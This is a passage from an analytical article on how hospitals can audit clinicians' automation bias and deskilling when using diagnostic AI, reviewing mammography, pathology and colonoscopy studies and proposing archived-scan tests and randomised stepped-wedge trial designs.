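| Later: calibrated trust | 2.0 | 2.0 | 46% | 2% | 6% |
| Later: over-trust | 2.0 | 0.8 | 30% | 10% | 12% |
| Later: deskilling | 1.0 | 1.0 | 46% | 14% | 17% |

Calibrated trust and deskilling produce the same correct rejection rate, 46%, but only deskilled clinicians do worse with the AI off. Over-trusting clinicians still read as well as ever without the AI, but make much worse decisions when they use it.

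Milder over-trust is harder to detect because clinicians who have only lowered their cut-off too far keep a d' of 2.0 in both tests, just as well-calibrated clinicians do. To tell the two groups apart, the auditor has to compare each clinician's cut-off with the best one for the hospital's stated trade-off between the two errors.

### When the AI misses a cancer

False flags may do less harm than a wrong "clean" result. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had 10 NHS breast screening readers examine 60 mammograms, first without AI and six weeks later with it. The set included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 cancer-free cases it had wrongly flagged. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On the wrongly flagged cases, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers raised fewer false alarms with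 the false flags visible.

The way the AI displayed its flags may explain this odd result. It marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a flag could come with a low score. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a cancer-free case with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the 10 readers marked something suspicious there without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. The alert in the PE study shows only a yes, without a score, so its false flags could be more persuasive.

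Both changes also mean that readers called fewer cases suspicious in the second round. Everyone read without AI first, so the order of the rounds might explain some of the shift. Giving half the readers the AI in the first round would have tested this.

The eye-tracking differences were small. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. On the wrongly flagged cases, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. Taib and colleagues, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), interpret these as reduced search effort and a more superficial review of false flags. But readers can look less without being careless. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI detected cancer more accurately while spending more time on suspicious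 areas and less on the rest of the breast.

An audit of PE flags should therefore also include scans on which the AI missed a clot. In the PE study, the rate of diagnoses on unflagged scans stayed flat, which suggests that this kind of over-reliance didn't grow, but it could have been there from the first day.

### Overturned answers in pathology

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. A common genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 assisted readings (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI switched to its wrong answer. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong switched to the AI's correct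 answer.

The 7% is a share of all 560 readings, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was already wrong, so the chance that an expert gives way to wrong advice must be higher. But some experts might have changed their answers anyway. Nobody repeated the task without AI, which would have shown how much estimates vary from one reading to the next.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured *anchoring*, the influence of a number on a person's own estimate. When the AI's estimate was 10 points higher, the expert's final estimate was about 4.4 points higher. The expert's own first estimate had a slightly stronger influence, at 5.5 points. This much influence from the AI may be reasonable, because giving independent advice about half the weight is often sensible. But the experts also moved towards inaccurate AI estimates, although less strongly.

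With a 10-second countdown, the AI's influence rose from 4.1 to 4.8 points. Experts switched from right to wrong 19 times both with and without the countdown, but in those cases their estimates were off by an average of 28 points with it and 19 points without it. A test without time limits may therefore miss some of the harm caused by wrong AI output on a busy shift.

### What a single session can show

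Earlier experiments showed that wrong advice misleads clinicians in several fields. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), discussed earlier, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as an AI's. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the suggestions were right on the first 10 cases, to establish the AI's credibility, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Every reader saw the 10 correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show whether that good record made them more likely to defer to the AI.

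Also in 2023, Bernstein and colleagues found that wrong AI results led radiologists to make more errors on chest X-rays, and Jabbour and colleagues found that deliberately biased predictions made hospital clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. In a 2025 follow-up, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. For conditions the AI got wrong, the clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its prediction.

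These experiments show that clinicians are susceptible to wrong advice, but not that they become more susceptible with use, because none of the experiments followed the same clinicians through months of working with an AI. According to Hall, Taib's readers had little exposure to AI, so years of routine use can't explain their results. If clinicians already accept many false flags when they start using an AI, automation bias could be common in a department without contributing to a fall in its rejection rate.

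### Starting from too little trust

Clinicians may reject fewer flags partly because they are correcting an earlier tendency to underuse the AI, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed that experiment's data on 227 radiologists and 324 patients. The radiologists' yes-or-no judgements on chest X-rays agreed with an expert panel 90.1% of the time without AI and 90.6% with it. Underuse of good advice could explain so small a gain, but so could an AI that adds little to a radiologist's own reading.

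Martin also found that radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy gained more from the AI than equally accurate colleagues whose confidence did not. An auditor should therefore ask clinicians how sure they are of each answer during a test. A clinician who is overconfident in their own reading could reject true flags even if they judge the AI's accuracy correctly.

Clinicians also seem to underuse AI in live work. In a Swedish screening trial of about 55,000 women, according to DOTmed, radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist, even though the AI identified cancer at a higher rate.

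Clinicians can trust an AI too little overall and still follow some of its mistakes. In the earlier example, the radiologist who underestimated the PPV accepted 16% of false flags. An experimenter who planted only false flags might therefore report automation bias, even though the radiologist's main problem was distrust.

A useful test therefore includes true flags as well as false ones. If clinicians start with too little trust in the AI and then correct this, repeated tests should show a large fall in rejected true flags, a smaller rise in accepted false flags per 1,000 live flags, and no change in how well clinicians read without the AI.

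### Reading without AI: the colonoscopy dispute

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where doctors examine the bowel with a camera and an AI marks possible polyps on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such an AI in late 2021. After that, the date determined whether a centre's AI was on or off. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 AI-off examinations from the three months after.

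Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

The before-and-after design does not rule out other explanations. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the records gave no reason for the examination for 37% of the patients in the main comparison. All four centres started using the AI within three weeks of each other, so no centre remained without it for comparison.

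The examinations with AI give some support to this objection. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, also below the original 28.4%. If the patients and the doctors' skill had stayed the same, a helpful AI should have raised the rate above 28.4%. A change in patients would explain why both later rates were lower, although a large enough loss of skill could also outweigh the AI's help.

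Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That seems more plausible than experts losing in three months a skill they built over decades, and their motivation and focus might recover quickly if the AI stayed off. An AI-off test measures both ability and effort, and a decline in either puts patients at risk when the AI is unavailable.

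Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title, argue that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination when a tool reliably finds polyps. They recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

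The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses later evidence against deskilling, a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues of more than 4,700 colonoscopies at one centre. Detection without AI did not decline after the AI was introduced, and it improved among doctors who had started with high detection rates. However, the study team included developers of the AI, and the doctors may have improved over the three years for reasons unrelated to it.

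Total detection rates can hide differences in what doctors find. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often in examinations without AI, and suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill.

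### A test to repeat every six months

A hospital can avoid many of these problems by testing clinicians on archived scans, because the patients stay the same between rounds. The following protocol would suit a department of about 20 radiologists.

1. **Build a bank of scans.** Use the blinded expert verdicts described earlier to decide which scans show a clot. Choose false flags that the AI really raised, such as lymph nodes, because invented ones may be too easy to spot. Store the output of one version of the AI and use it in every round.
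2. **Divide the bank into matched sets of 30.** Each set has 12 true flags, 12 false flags, 3 clots that the AI missed and 3 clot-free scans that it left unflagged. Match the sets on clot size, position and image quality.
3. **Test every six months, starting just before the AI goes live.** In each round, a clinician reads one set with the AI and another with it off. Half of the clinicians start with the AI and half without.
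4. **Rotate the sets.** Nobody sees the same set twice, but every set appears in every round and in both conditions. A difficult set then can't look like a loss of skill.
5. **Test new users in the same rounds.** They read the same sets, so comparing them with experienced users helps to separate exposure from other changes over time.
6. **Record more than the answer.** Save the position of any clot reported, the clinician's confidence and the time spent on each scan.
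7. **Give feedback only afterwards.** Clinicians who learn the answers during a round also learn where the AI goes wrong, which changes the trust that the test is supposed to measure. Keep answers to individual scans until the last round, because colleagues will still be reading those sets.

Six rounds of this kind take two and a half years and need 12 sets, or 360 scans. The scans include 144 false flags. A health system the size of the one in the PE study would produce that many in about 15 months if one flag in ten is false.

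If 20 clinicians each judge 12 false flags, a round gives 240 decisions. A correct rejection rate of 46% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points if those decisions were independent. The real margin is somewhat wider because several clinicians read the same scans. For a single clinician, the margin is about 28 points, so a hospital should not use one round to judge individuals.

The AI should be off for the whole set, with no message on individual scans. Jabbour and colleagues tested a system that hid its wrong predictions and displayed a notice that it was deferring to the clinician. This recovered some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians left more conditions untreated than they had before AI was involved, apparently because they treated a hidden prediction as information about the case.

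### How a test differs from live work

**Practice.** By the fifth round, an experienced user has taken the test four times, while a newcomer has never seen it. The auditor can have some randomly chosen clinicians start the tests a year late. If they do as well as previously tested colleagues with the same exposure, practice has had little effect. Several of the experiments above don't control for practice. Taib's readers and Rosbach's experts all worked without AI first, so any benefit from having seen the images before would be counted as a benefit of AI.

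**Awareness.** People usually take more care when they know someone is checking their work. The auditor can use this by comparing the test results with the blinded re-read of live flags. If clinicians reject 85% of false flags in the test but only 30% of similar ones in live work, they can recognise the AI's mistakes but are failing to do so on the job, which suggests habituation or lack of time. If they reject 30% in both, a reminder to be careful probably won't help.

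Half of the flags in this protocol are false, compared with perhaps one in ten in live work. A radiologist who notices this should become more sceptical. In the earlier example, the best correct rejection rate is 84% when half of all flags are false but only 46% when one in ten is, so the rate in the test doesn't estimate the live rate. It can still show change over time if the mix stays the same and clinicians don't learn what it is. A realistic mix would solve the problem, but each clinician would have to read 120 flagged scans to see 12 false flags.

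Readers miss disease more often when it is rarer, according to Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard Medical School quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025). A test in which half of the scans contain a clot may therefore make clinicians look more vigilant than they are in practice.

**Planted flags on live patients** would remove most of these differences, but they could cause serious harm. A patient might receive blood thinners for a clot that the auditor invented, and hiding a true flag could leave a real clot untreated. Clinicians who found out would have good reason to distrust later flags, which would change the behaviour under study. Switching the AI off for some live patients is easier to justify, because they receive the same reading as patients did before the AI arrived.

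### Recording a reading before the flag appears

A hospital can also ask clinicians to record their own answers before they see the AI's, so that it can calculate the reliance measures RAIR and RSR.

Having clinicians give their own rating before they see the AI's may not prevent much automation bias. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the wrong rating in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they had to give their own rating first, they changed it towards the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Chance could easily explain a difference this small.

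Adding a heat map to the rating roughly halved both figures, to 17.8% and 17.2%. But the radiologists always saw the heat maps in their third and last session with the same mammograms, so familiarity with the cases may have helped. The AI in the PE study shows a heat map, so hospitals using it may already have any benefit heat maps bring.

Clinicians may also stick to their first answer once they have recorded it, which would raise the rejection rate for both true and false flags. Others may do the first reading less carefully because they know the AI will check it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they merely expected AI support. A first reading made while waiting for a flag may therefore understate how well a clinician can read with the AI off.

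The auditor can measure these effects by asking clinicians for a first reading on a random half of the test scans. If they reject more flags in that half, the request has changed their decisions.

Clinicians should also record their confidence before and after seeing the flag, and the reason for any change. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents sometimes kept their rating but became more or less confident in it, which a yes-or-no record would not show. Their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

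## Randomising when clinicians start and stop seeing flags

To find out whether repeated use of the AI has changed how clinicians handle live flags, a hospital can randomise which clinicians see flags and when. Tests on archived scans show what clinicians can do, but not whether this change has occurred. Comparing experienced users with new hires, or early sites with late ones, can mislead if the groups differ in other ways. If start dates are assigned at random, a difference in how early and late starters handle flags is probably due to exposure.

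### Why randomising each scan misleads

The simplest trial randomises scans instead of clinicians. The software shows its output on a random half of the scans and hides it on the rest, and researchers compare the two halves. This works if the way a clinician reads one scan doesn't depend on the scans that came before. If seeing the AI's output changes how clinicians read later scans, the same clinicians carry that change into both halves, and none of them behaves like a clinician who always has the AI or one who never has it.

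Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, examine this problem using a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a computer's risk score only for defendants with even case numbers. In their model, a decision-maker who disagrees with the algorithm gives way to it with some probability, and earlier cases raise or lower that probability in one of three ways:

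- **Exposure.** People give way more often if they have seen the algorithm's output on a larger share of earlier cases.
- **Limited capacity.** They give way less often as they see more positive predictions, because they can't act on them all.
- **Low trust.** They give way less often as they see more of the algorithm's mistakes. This requires them to learn the truth before the next decision, which radiologists rarely do.

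In this invented example of the exposure model, radiologists would report no clot on 40% of flagged scans if the flags were hidden.

| AI output shown on earlier scans | Contrary readings changed when a flag appears | Flags rejected | Reduction due to the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 30% | 10 points |
| Half | 47.5% | 21% | 19 points |
| All | 70% | 12% | 28 points |

In a trial that randomised scans, flags would lower the rejection rate by 19 points, compared with 28 under full deployment. Under the capacity model, the trial would instead overstate how readily clinicians would follow a fully deployed AI, because clinicians who see only half of the positive predictions are less overloaded. The low-trust formula has the same structure, because these clinicians also see only half of the mistakes.

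The researchers who ran the Wisconsin trial checked whether the score in one case affected decisions in others and found no significant sign that it did. Raji and Liu argue that the check could not have detected this kind of dependence, because it shuffled which cases had a score but kept the overall share of cases with scores the same. In their models, decisions depend on that share.

They also simulated several judges deciding the Wisconsin cases. Changing how the scores were distributed among the judges changed the estimated effect on decisions by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, but made little difference for white men. Because the simulated judges behave as the model assumes, this shows how far off an estimate could be but doesn't measure the error in the real one.

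A trial can measure such carry-over by randomising at two levels. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this at a hospital in China. They randomly assigned 117 physicians to an exposed group and 62 to an unexposed group, then gave patients in a random half of the exposed physicians' appointments access to an AI chatbot before the visit. Access reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points. But the exposed physicians treated their other patients much as the unexposed physicians treated theirs, and the difference between the two groups of physicians disappeared as soon as the experiment ended.

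This is weak evidence that flags don't change radiologists. The experiment lasted a month, and patients had used the chatbot before only about 9% of visits to the exposed physicians. Those physicians also saw the AI's advice only through their patients, whereas a radiologist sees the AI's answer directly on scan after scan.

### Four effects of assistance

Wang and Baiocchi randomise clinicians and define four effects. Each compares outcomes under two histories of AI use at the same point in time, such as diagnostic accuracy in the twelfth month of a trial.

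| History of AI use | Accuracy in month 12 |
|---|---|
| Never assisted | 86% |
| First assisted this month | 88% |
| Assisted throughout | 91% |
| Assisted until last month, then withdrawn | 83% |

The **global effect** is the difference between always and never having the AI, here 91 − 86 = +5 points. The **immediate effect** is the AI's effect on someone who has never used it before, 88 − 86 = +2 points. Wang and Baiocchi call the exposure effect the **habituation effect**. It is the difference between long-standing users and first-time users who both have the AI now, 91 − 88 = +3 points. The **skilling effect** is the difference between people who have just lost the AI and people who never had it, 83 − 86 = −3 points.

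The first three are linked by an identity:

global effect = immediate effect + exposure effect

Experience with the AI has improved these clinicians' performance when they use it but reduced their unaided performance. Switching the AI off would lower experienced users' performance by 8 points, whereas switching it on raises a newcomer's by only 2. A trial comparing only the first and third rows would show a 5-point benefit but not the loss of unaided performance.

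The remedy depends on the signs of the immediate and exposure effects. If the AI harms accuracy at first but helps with experience, the hospital could let clinicians practise with it on stored scans before using it on patients. If the AI helps at first but the benefit shrinks, Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular retraining, or showing the AI's output only for cases where it is likely to be useful.

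The immediate effect can change over the year. Suppose it was +4 points in the first month, when nobody had earlier exposure, so the global effect was also +4. By month 12, the immediate effect has dropped to +2, perhaps because unaided clinicians have become more experienced or the patients have changed. Exposure has added 3 points, so the global effect is now +5. An auditor who tracked only the global effect would see a rise of 1 point and conclude that little had happened.

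The same comparisons work for the rejection rate. For clinicians without the AI, the auditor uses the would-be rejection rate from silent mode.

### The stepped double wedge

Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* to estimate all four effects. The design randomly assigns each clinician to have the AI throughout, never have it, start on one of several dates, or have it from the beginning and stop on one of several dates. An ordinary stepped-wedge trial has only the staggered starts. Basse, Ding and Toulis had already worked out how to stagger starts when people get used to a treatment, as when customers begin to ignore a company's promotional emails, in *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (2019). The staggered stops also make it possible to estimate the skilling effect.

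| Effect in a given month | Clinicians in the first group | Clinicians in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Assisted in every month so far | Not yet assisted |
| Immediate | Starting this month | Not yet assisted |
| Exposure | Assisted in every month so far | Starting this month |
| Skilling | Stopping this month | Not yet assisted |

Until they switch, clinicians due to stop seeing flags count as always assisted, and those due to start count as never assisted.

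Wang and Baiocchi derive the group sizes that minimise the combined error of the four estimates in the worst case. With 100 clinicians and five periods, their formulas put about 15 in the never-assisted group and 12 in the always-assisted group. They divide another 42 among four start dates and 30 among four stop dates. About 10 clinicians start on any one date, so the immediate and exposure effects for that period depend heavily on those few people. By the last period, only 27 of the 100 contribute to the estimate of the global effect. A hospital that wanted only that estimate would do better to divide all its clinicians between the always-assisted and never-assisted groups.

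The never-assisted clinicians provide the comparison that the colonoscopy study lacked.

### How large the error from randomising scans could be

Wang and Baiocchi use three simple models of changing behaviour to calculate how far the estimate from a trial that randomises scans would be from the global effect on accuracy. With *growing automation bias*, clinicians agree with the AI more often as their exposure increases, whether or not it is right. With *growing alert fatigue*, they agree less often after seeing it make mistakes. With *growing calibrated reliance*, they agree more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong.

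Let p be the share of scans on which the trial shows the AI's output, a the AI's accuracy, and b the carry-over, meaning how much full exposure eventually changes the probability of agreement. Under growing automation bias, clinicians who always have the AI become more likely to agree with it by b. Clinicians who have it on a share p of scans change by only p × b, so the trial misses (1 − p) × b. On a yes-or-no question, someone who agrees with the AI is right with probability a, and someone who disagrees is right with probability 1 − a. Each extra agreement therefore adds 2a − 1 to accuracy, and the long-run bias is

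−(1 − p)(2a − 1)b

If the trial shows half of the AI's output, the AI is right 90% of the time, and the carry-over is 0.2, then the bias is −0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2, or −8 percentage points. An AI that raised accuracy by 10 points in full use would appear to raise it by only 2.

| Model | Long-run bias | Bias when p = 0.5 and a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Growing automation bias | −(1 − p)(2a − 1)b | −8 points if b = 0.2 |
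| Growing alert fatigue | −(1 − p)(2a − 1)(1 − a)b | +0.8 points if b = −0.2 |
| Growing calibrated reliance | −(1 − p)b | −10 points if b = 0.2 |

Alert fatigue causes little bias in this example because an AI that is right 90% of the time makes few mistakes that could discourage clinicians.

"Automation bias" is an odd name for the first model, because clinicians become *more* accurate as they defer more. The model assumes that the AI is equally likely to be right whether or not the clinician would have agreed with it, so the clinician's doubts don't help predict whether the AI is right. In practice, they usually help somewhat. In the over-trust case described earlier, 90% of all flags were true, but only 70% of the flags that clinicians rejected in the first year were true. Using 70% for a in the formula halves the bias, to −4 points.

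People may also adapt less smoothly than they do in these models. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people learned after each task whether an AI had been right, then estimated its future accuracy. They left their estimate unchanged in 67.3% of cases.

### How many clinicians the design needs

The double wedge avoids the bias but gives noisier estimates, because it compares different clinicians and uses fewer of their decisions for each effect. Wang and Baiocchi simulated how many clinicians it needs before its estimate of the global effect is more accurate overall than one from randomising cases. Under growing automation bias, it needs about 175 clinicians for a carry-over of 0.2, 833 for 0.1, and 3,678 for 0.05. Under calibrated reliance, it needs only about 260 for a carry-over of 0.1. Under alert fatigue, it needs about 5,827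 even for a carry-over of −0.2.

In the PE study, 187 radiologists signed scans after the AI was introduced, so even a large health system would only just reach the lowest automation-bias threshold. The thresholds also apply only to the global effect. Randomising cases gives no straightforward estimate of the other three effects, however many clinicians take part, and these include the exposure effect, which is the main one needed to audit falling rejections.

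Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, published since 2023, in which at least some people used the algorithm more than once. Only 51 (18.6%) examined whether the algorithm's effect changed with repeated use or persisted after it was removed. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, who made 28 decisions each, and three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written cases. An AI tool searched for and screened the trials, and one researcher checked and corrected the data, so the count may be slightly off.

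### Separating true flags from false ones

A negative exposure effect means that experienced users make worse decisions with the AI than first-time users do. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that the effect doesn't show why, and they recommend interviews to find out. Clinicians may have begun to accept whatever the AI marks, or to ignore the AI even when it is right.

An auditor can narrow this down by making the same comparisons separately for true and false flags. The AI runs in silent mode for clinicians who can't see its output, so the auditor knows which scans it flagged in every group. Blinded experts then check a sample of flags from each group, as in the re-read described earlier. In the invented example below, 80% of flags are true, and the three cases show different ways exposure could lower accuracy on flagged scans by 5 points.

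| | True flags rejected | False flags rejected | All flags rejected | Accuracy on flagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assisted this month | 10% | 80% | 24% | 88% |
| Assisted throughout: accept flags too readily | 5% | 35% | 11% | 83% |
| Assisted throughout: ignore flags | 17.5% | 85% | 31% | 83% |
| Assisted throughout: judge flags less well | 14% | 71% | 25% | 83% |

The overall rejection rate is enough to separate the second row from the third, because experienced users who reject fewer flags than first-time users have not started to ignore flags. The split matters more for the last row, where clinicians miss more clots and accept more false flags, but their overall rejection rate hardly changes.

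Even the second row doesn't prove automation bias. Per 1,000 flags, these clinicians accept 90 more false flags but miss 40 fewer clots. That is an improvement if a missed clot is more than 2.25 times as harmful as an unnecessary diagnosis. Otherwise, the auditor still needs the logs to tell automation bias from habituation.

The auditor can use scans with hidden flags to split the skilling effect in the same way. If clinicians who have just lost the AI miss more clots than never-assisted clinicians and also mistake more lymph nodes for clots, they have become worse at telling the two apart. If they miss more clots but make fewer false diagnoses, they may just require stronger evidence when no flag supports them.

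### Running the trial in a working hospital

**Colleagues influence each other.** The four comparisons assume that a clinician's decisions depend only on their own history with the AI. But a radiologist without flags may still hear from colleagues that the AI is usually right, or sign a report drafted by a resident who saw the flag. This makes the groups more alike and hides part of the effect. The hospital can randomise whole teams or sites instead, provided they don't share staff. In the PE study, radiologists worked at two sites on average, so many of the sites would have to be randomised together.

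**The AI may change.** Wang and Baiocchi assume that the same algorithm runs throughout. If an urgent update is unavoidable, the hospital should install it for every group on the same day, including those in silent mode. Comparisons within a month then stay fair, because everyone's flags come from the same version. But experienced users will have formed their habits with the old version, so the exposure effect will no longer be the effect of experience with a single product.

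If the AI still moves flagged scans to the top of the queue, radiologists who can't see the flags may guess which scans were flagged. If it moves them up only for radiologists who can see the flags, those radiologists may receive a different mix of scans. The hospital could keep the same priority for everyone and add some random unflagged scans near the top. Reading flagged scans sooner could also help patients whatever the radiologist decides, so the trial should compare diagnoses rather than deaths.

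**One hospital has few clinicians.** A double wedge with 12 monthly periods has 24 schedules, so a department with 24 radiologists would have one person on each. With three half-year periods there are only six schedules, so the same department would have four people on each. Several hospitals can also pool their results.

Even then, there may be too few flags. Suppose ten very busy radiologists with long exposure and ten equally busy first-time users each see 10 flags in three months, or 100 flags per group. If the first group rejects 12% and the second 30%, the 18-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, or more if individual radiologists differ a lot. That could be enough to show that exposure lowers the rejection rate. But if one flag in ten is false, each group sees only about 10 false flags, far too few to show whether correct rejections fell. To show that, the hospital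 would need to pool data from more sites or give the randomised groups the tests on archived scans.

### Withholding flags from patients' doctors

Delaying the AI is easier to justify than taking it away. Until a clinician starts using it, their patients get the care they would have had anyway, and a hospital that can't install the AI everywhere at once may as well randomise the order. *Automated screening for clinically ascertained loss of cerebral functions* is the protocol for a trial of a tool that screens patients with severe brain injury. Hospitals start using the tool in random order over 30 months, and all of them get it.

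Ethics boards have sometimes allowed such trials without individual consent. In *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse*, ten US hospitals began, in random order, a programme to reduce unnecessary antibiotics, and the boards waived consent because they considered the risk minimal. They might not consider it minimal in a trial that hid warnings of possible blood clots.

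Withdrawing flags carries more risk, because clinicians may have come to depend on the AI. If a health system the size of the one in the PE study hid flags from half of its radiologists for two weeks, they would miss seeing about 22 flags. If 20 of those flags marked real clots, and the radiologists missed an extra 10% of clots without them, two more patients would have an untreated clot.

A radiologist outside the trial could review each hidden flag soon after the report is signed, and call the treating doctor if the report seems to have missed a clot. The auditor would still analyse the original report. Clinicians would have to know about this backup, which might make them less careful. But showing them the hidden flags after they sign instead would keep exposing them to the AI and give them feedback on every scan.

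The hospital can also hide only part of what the AI does. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, a trial at five NHS trusts, randomised days to have AI prioritisation or not. The person reporting each X-ray could see the AI's marks on both kinds of day. A trial of how clinicians respond to flags could instead hide the marks from some readers and keep AI prioritisation for every patient.

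### Smaller trials

**Randomised start dates.** A hospital group that is about to introduce an AI can randomise the order in which its sites start, at little extra cost. In any month, comparing sites that started early with sites that have just started gives an estimate of the exposure effect. The design can't estimate the skilling effect, because nobody stops seeing flags, or the global effect once the last site has started.

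*AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (Bueno da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind in nine Brazilian cities, where general practitioners read chest X-rays. The cities start using the AI in random order at monthly intervals. The researchers chose clinics that don't share staff, and they will not change the AI or its thresholds during the trial. Data collection began in January 2026, and they expect to publish the results by January 2027.

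Its main purpose is to compare accuracy with and without AI, but its records could also provide evidence about unaided skill. Once a city has the AI, physicians still record their own reading before they see the AI's output. Comparing those first readings with readings in cities still waiting for it would roughly estimate a skilling effect, without withholding the AI from anyone who has started. The estimate would be imperfect because physicians may read less carefully when they expect the AI's answer.

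As in a non-random rollout, the analysis has to let the effect vary with time since each site started. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* shows that an analysis based on calendar time can estimate an effect with the wrong sign when the effect depends on how long a site has been exposed.

**Short withdrawal periods** suit a hospital where everyone already uses the AI. The hospital can hide the flags from a few randomly chosen clinicians at a time, for a week or two each, and compare them with colleagues who still have them. In the month-12 example, this would show an 8-point drop, from 91% to 83%. The drop combines the 5 points that the AI adds for long-standing users with the 3 points that they have lost without it, so it is not evidence of lost skill on its own. Only a comparison with never-assisted clinicians could separate the two. A hospital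 that has none left can repeat the withdrawal each year to see whether the drop grows, though growth may also mean that the AI has become more useful. It can also compare experienced users with new hires who haven't worked with such an AI.

Withdrawing the AI for a single case is less informative. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians reviewed four written cases and had AI advice on all but one randomly chosen case. The study used that case to represent unaided decisions, although some clinicians had already received advice on up to three others.

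Performance can also drop when AI is withdrawn, even if people haven't lost an established skill. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, randomly gave some people an AI assistant for 11 fraction problems, then removed it without warning for three more. These people solved 71% of the last three, compared with 77% for people who had never had the AI. The session took about 15 minutes, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions. They may have missed practice that the others got, or become less willing to work through a problem. The drop was largest among those who said they had mainly used the AI to get answers, but people chose how to use it, so that use may not have caused the larger drop.

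An audit therefore needs to follow radiologists beyond their first day without flags. If they do badly on Monday but read as well as never-assisted colleagues by Friday, they probably needed to get used to searching the whole scan again. If they are still behind after two weeks, they are more likely to have lost some skill, and the hospital should arrange practice without the AI before an outage.
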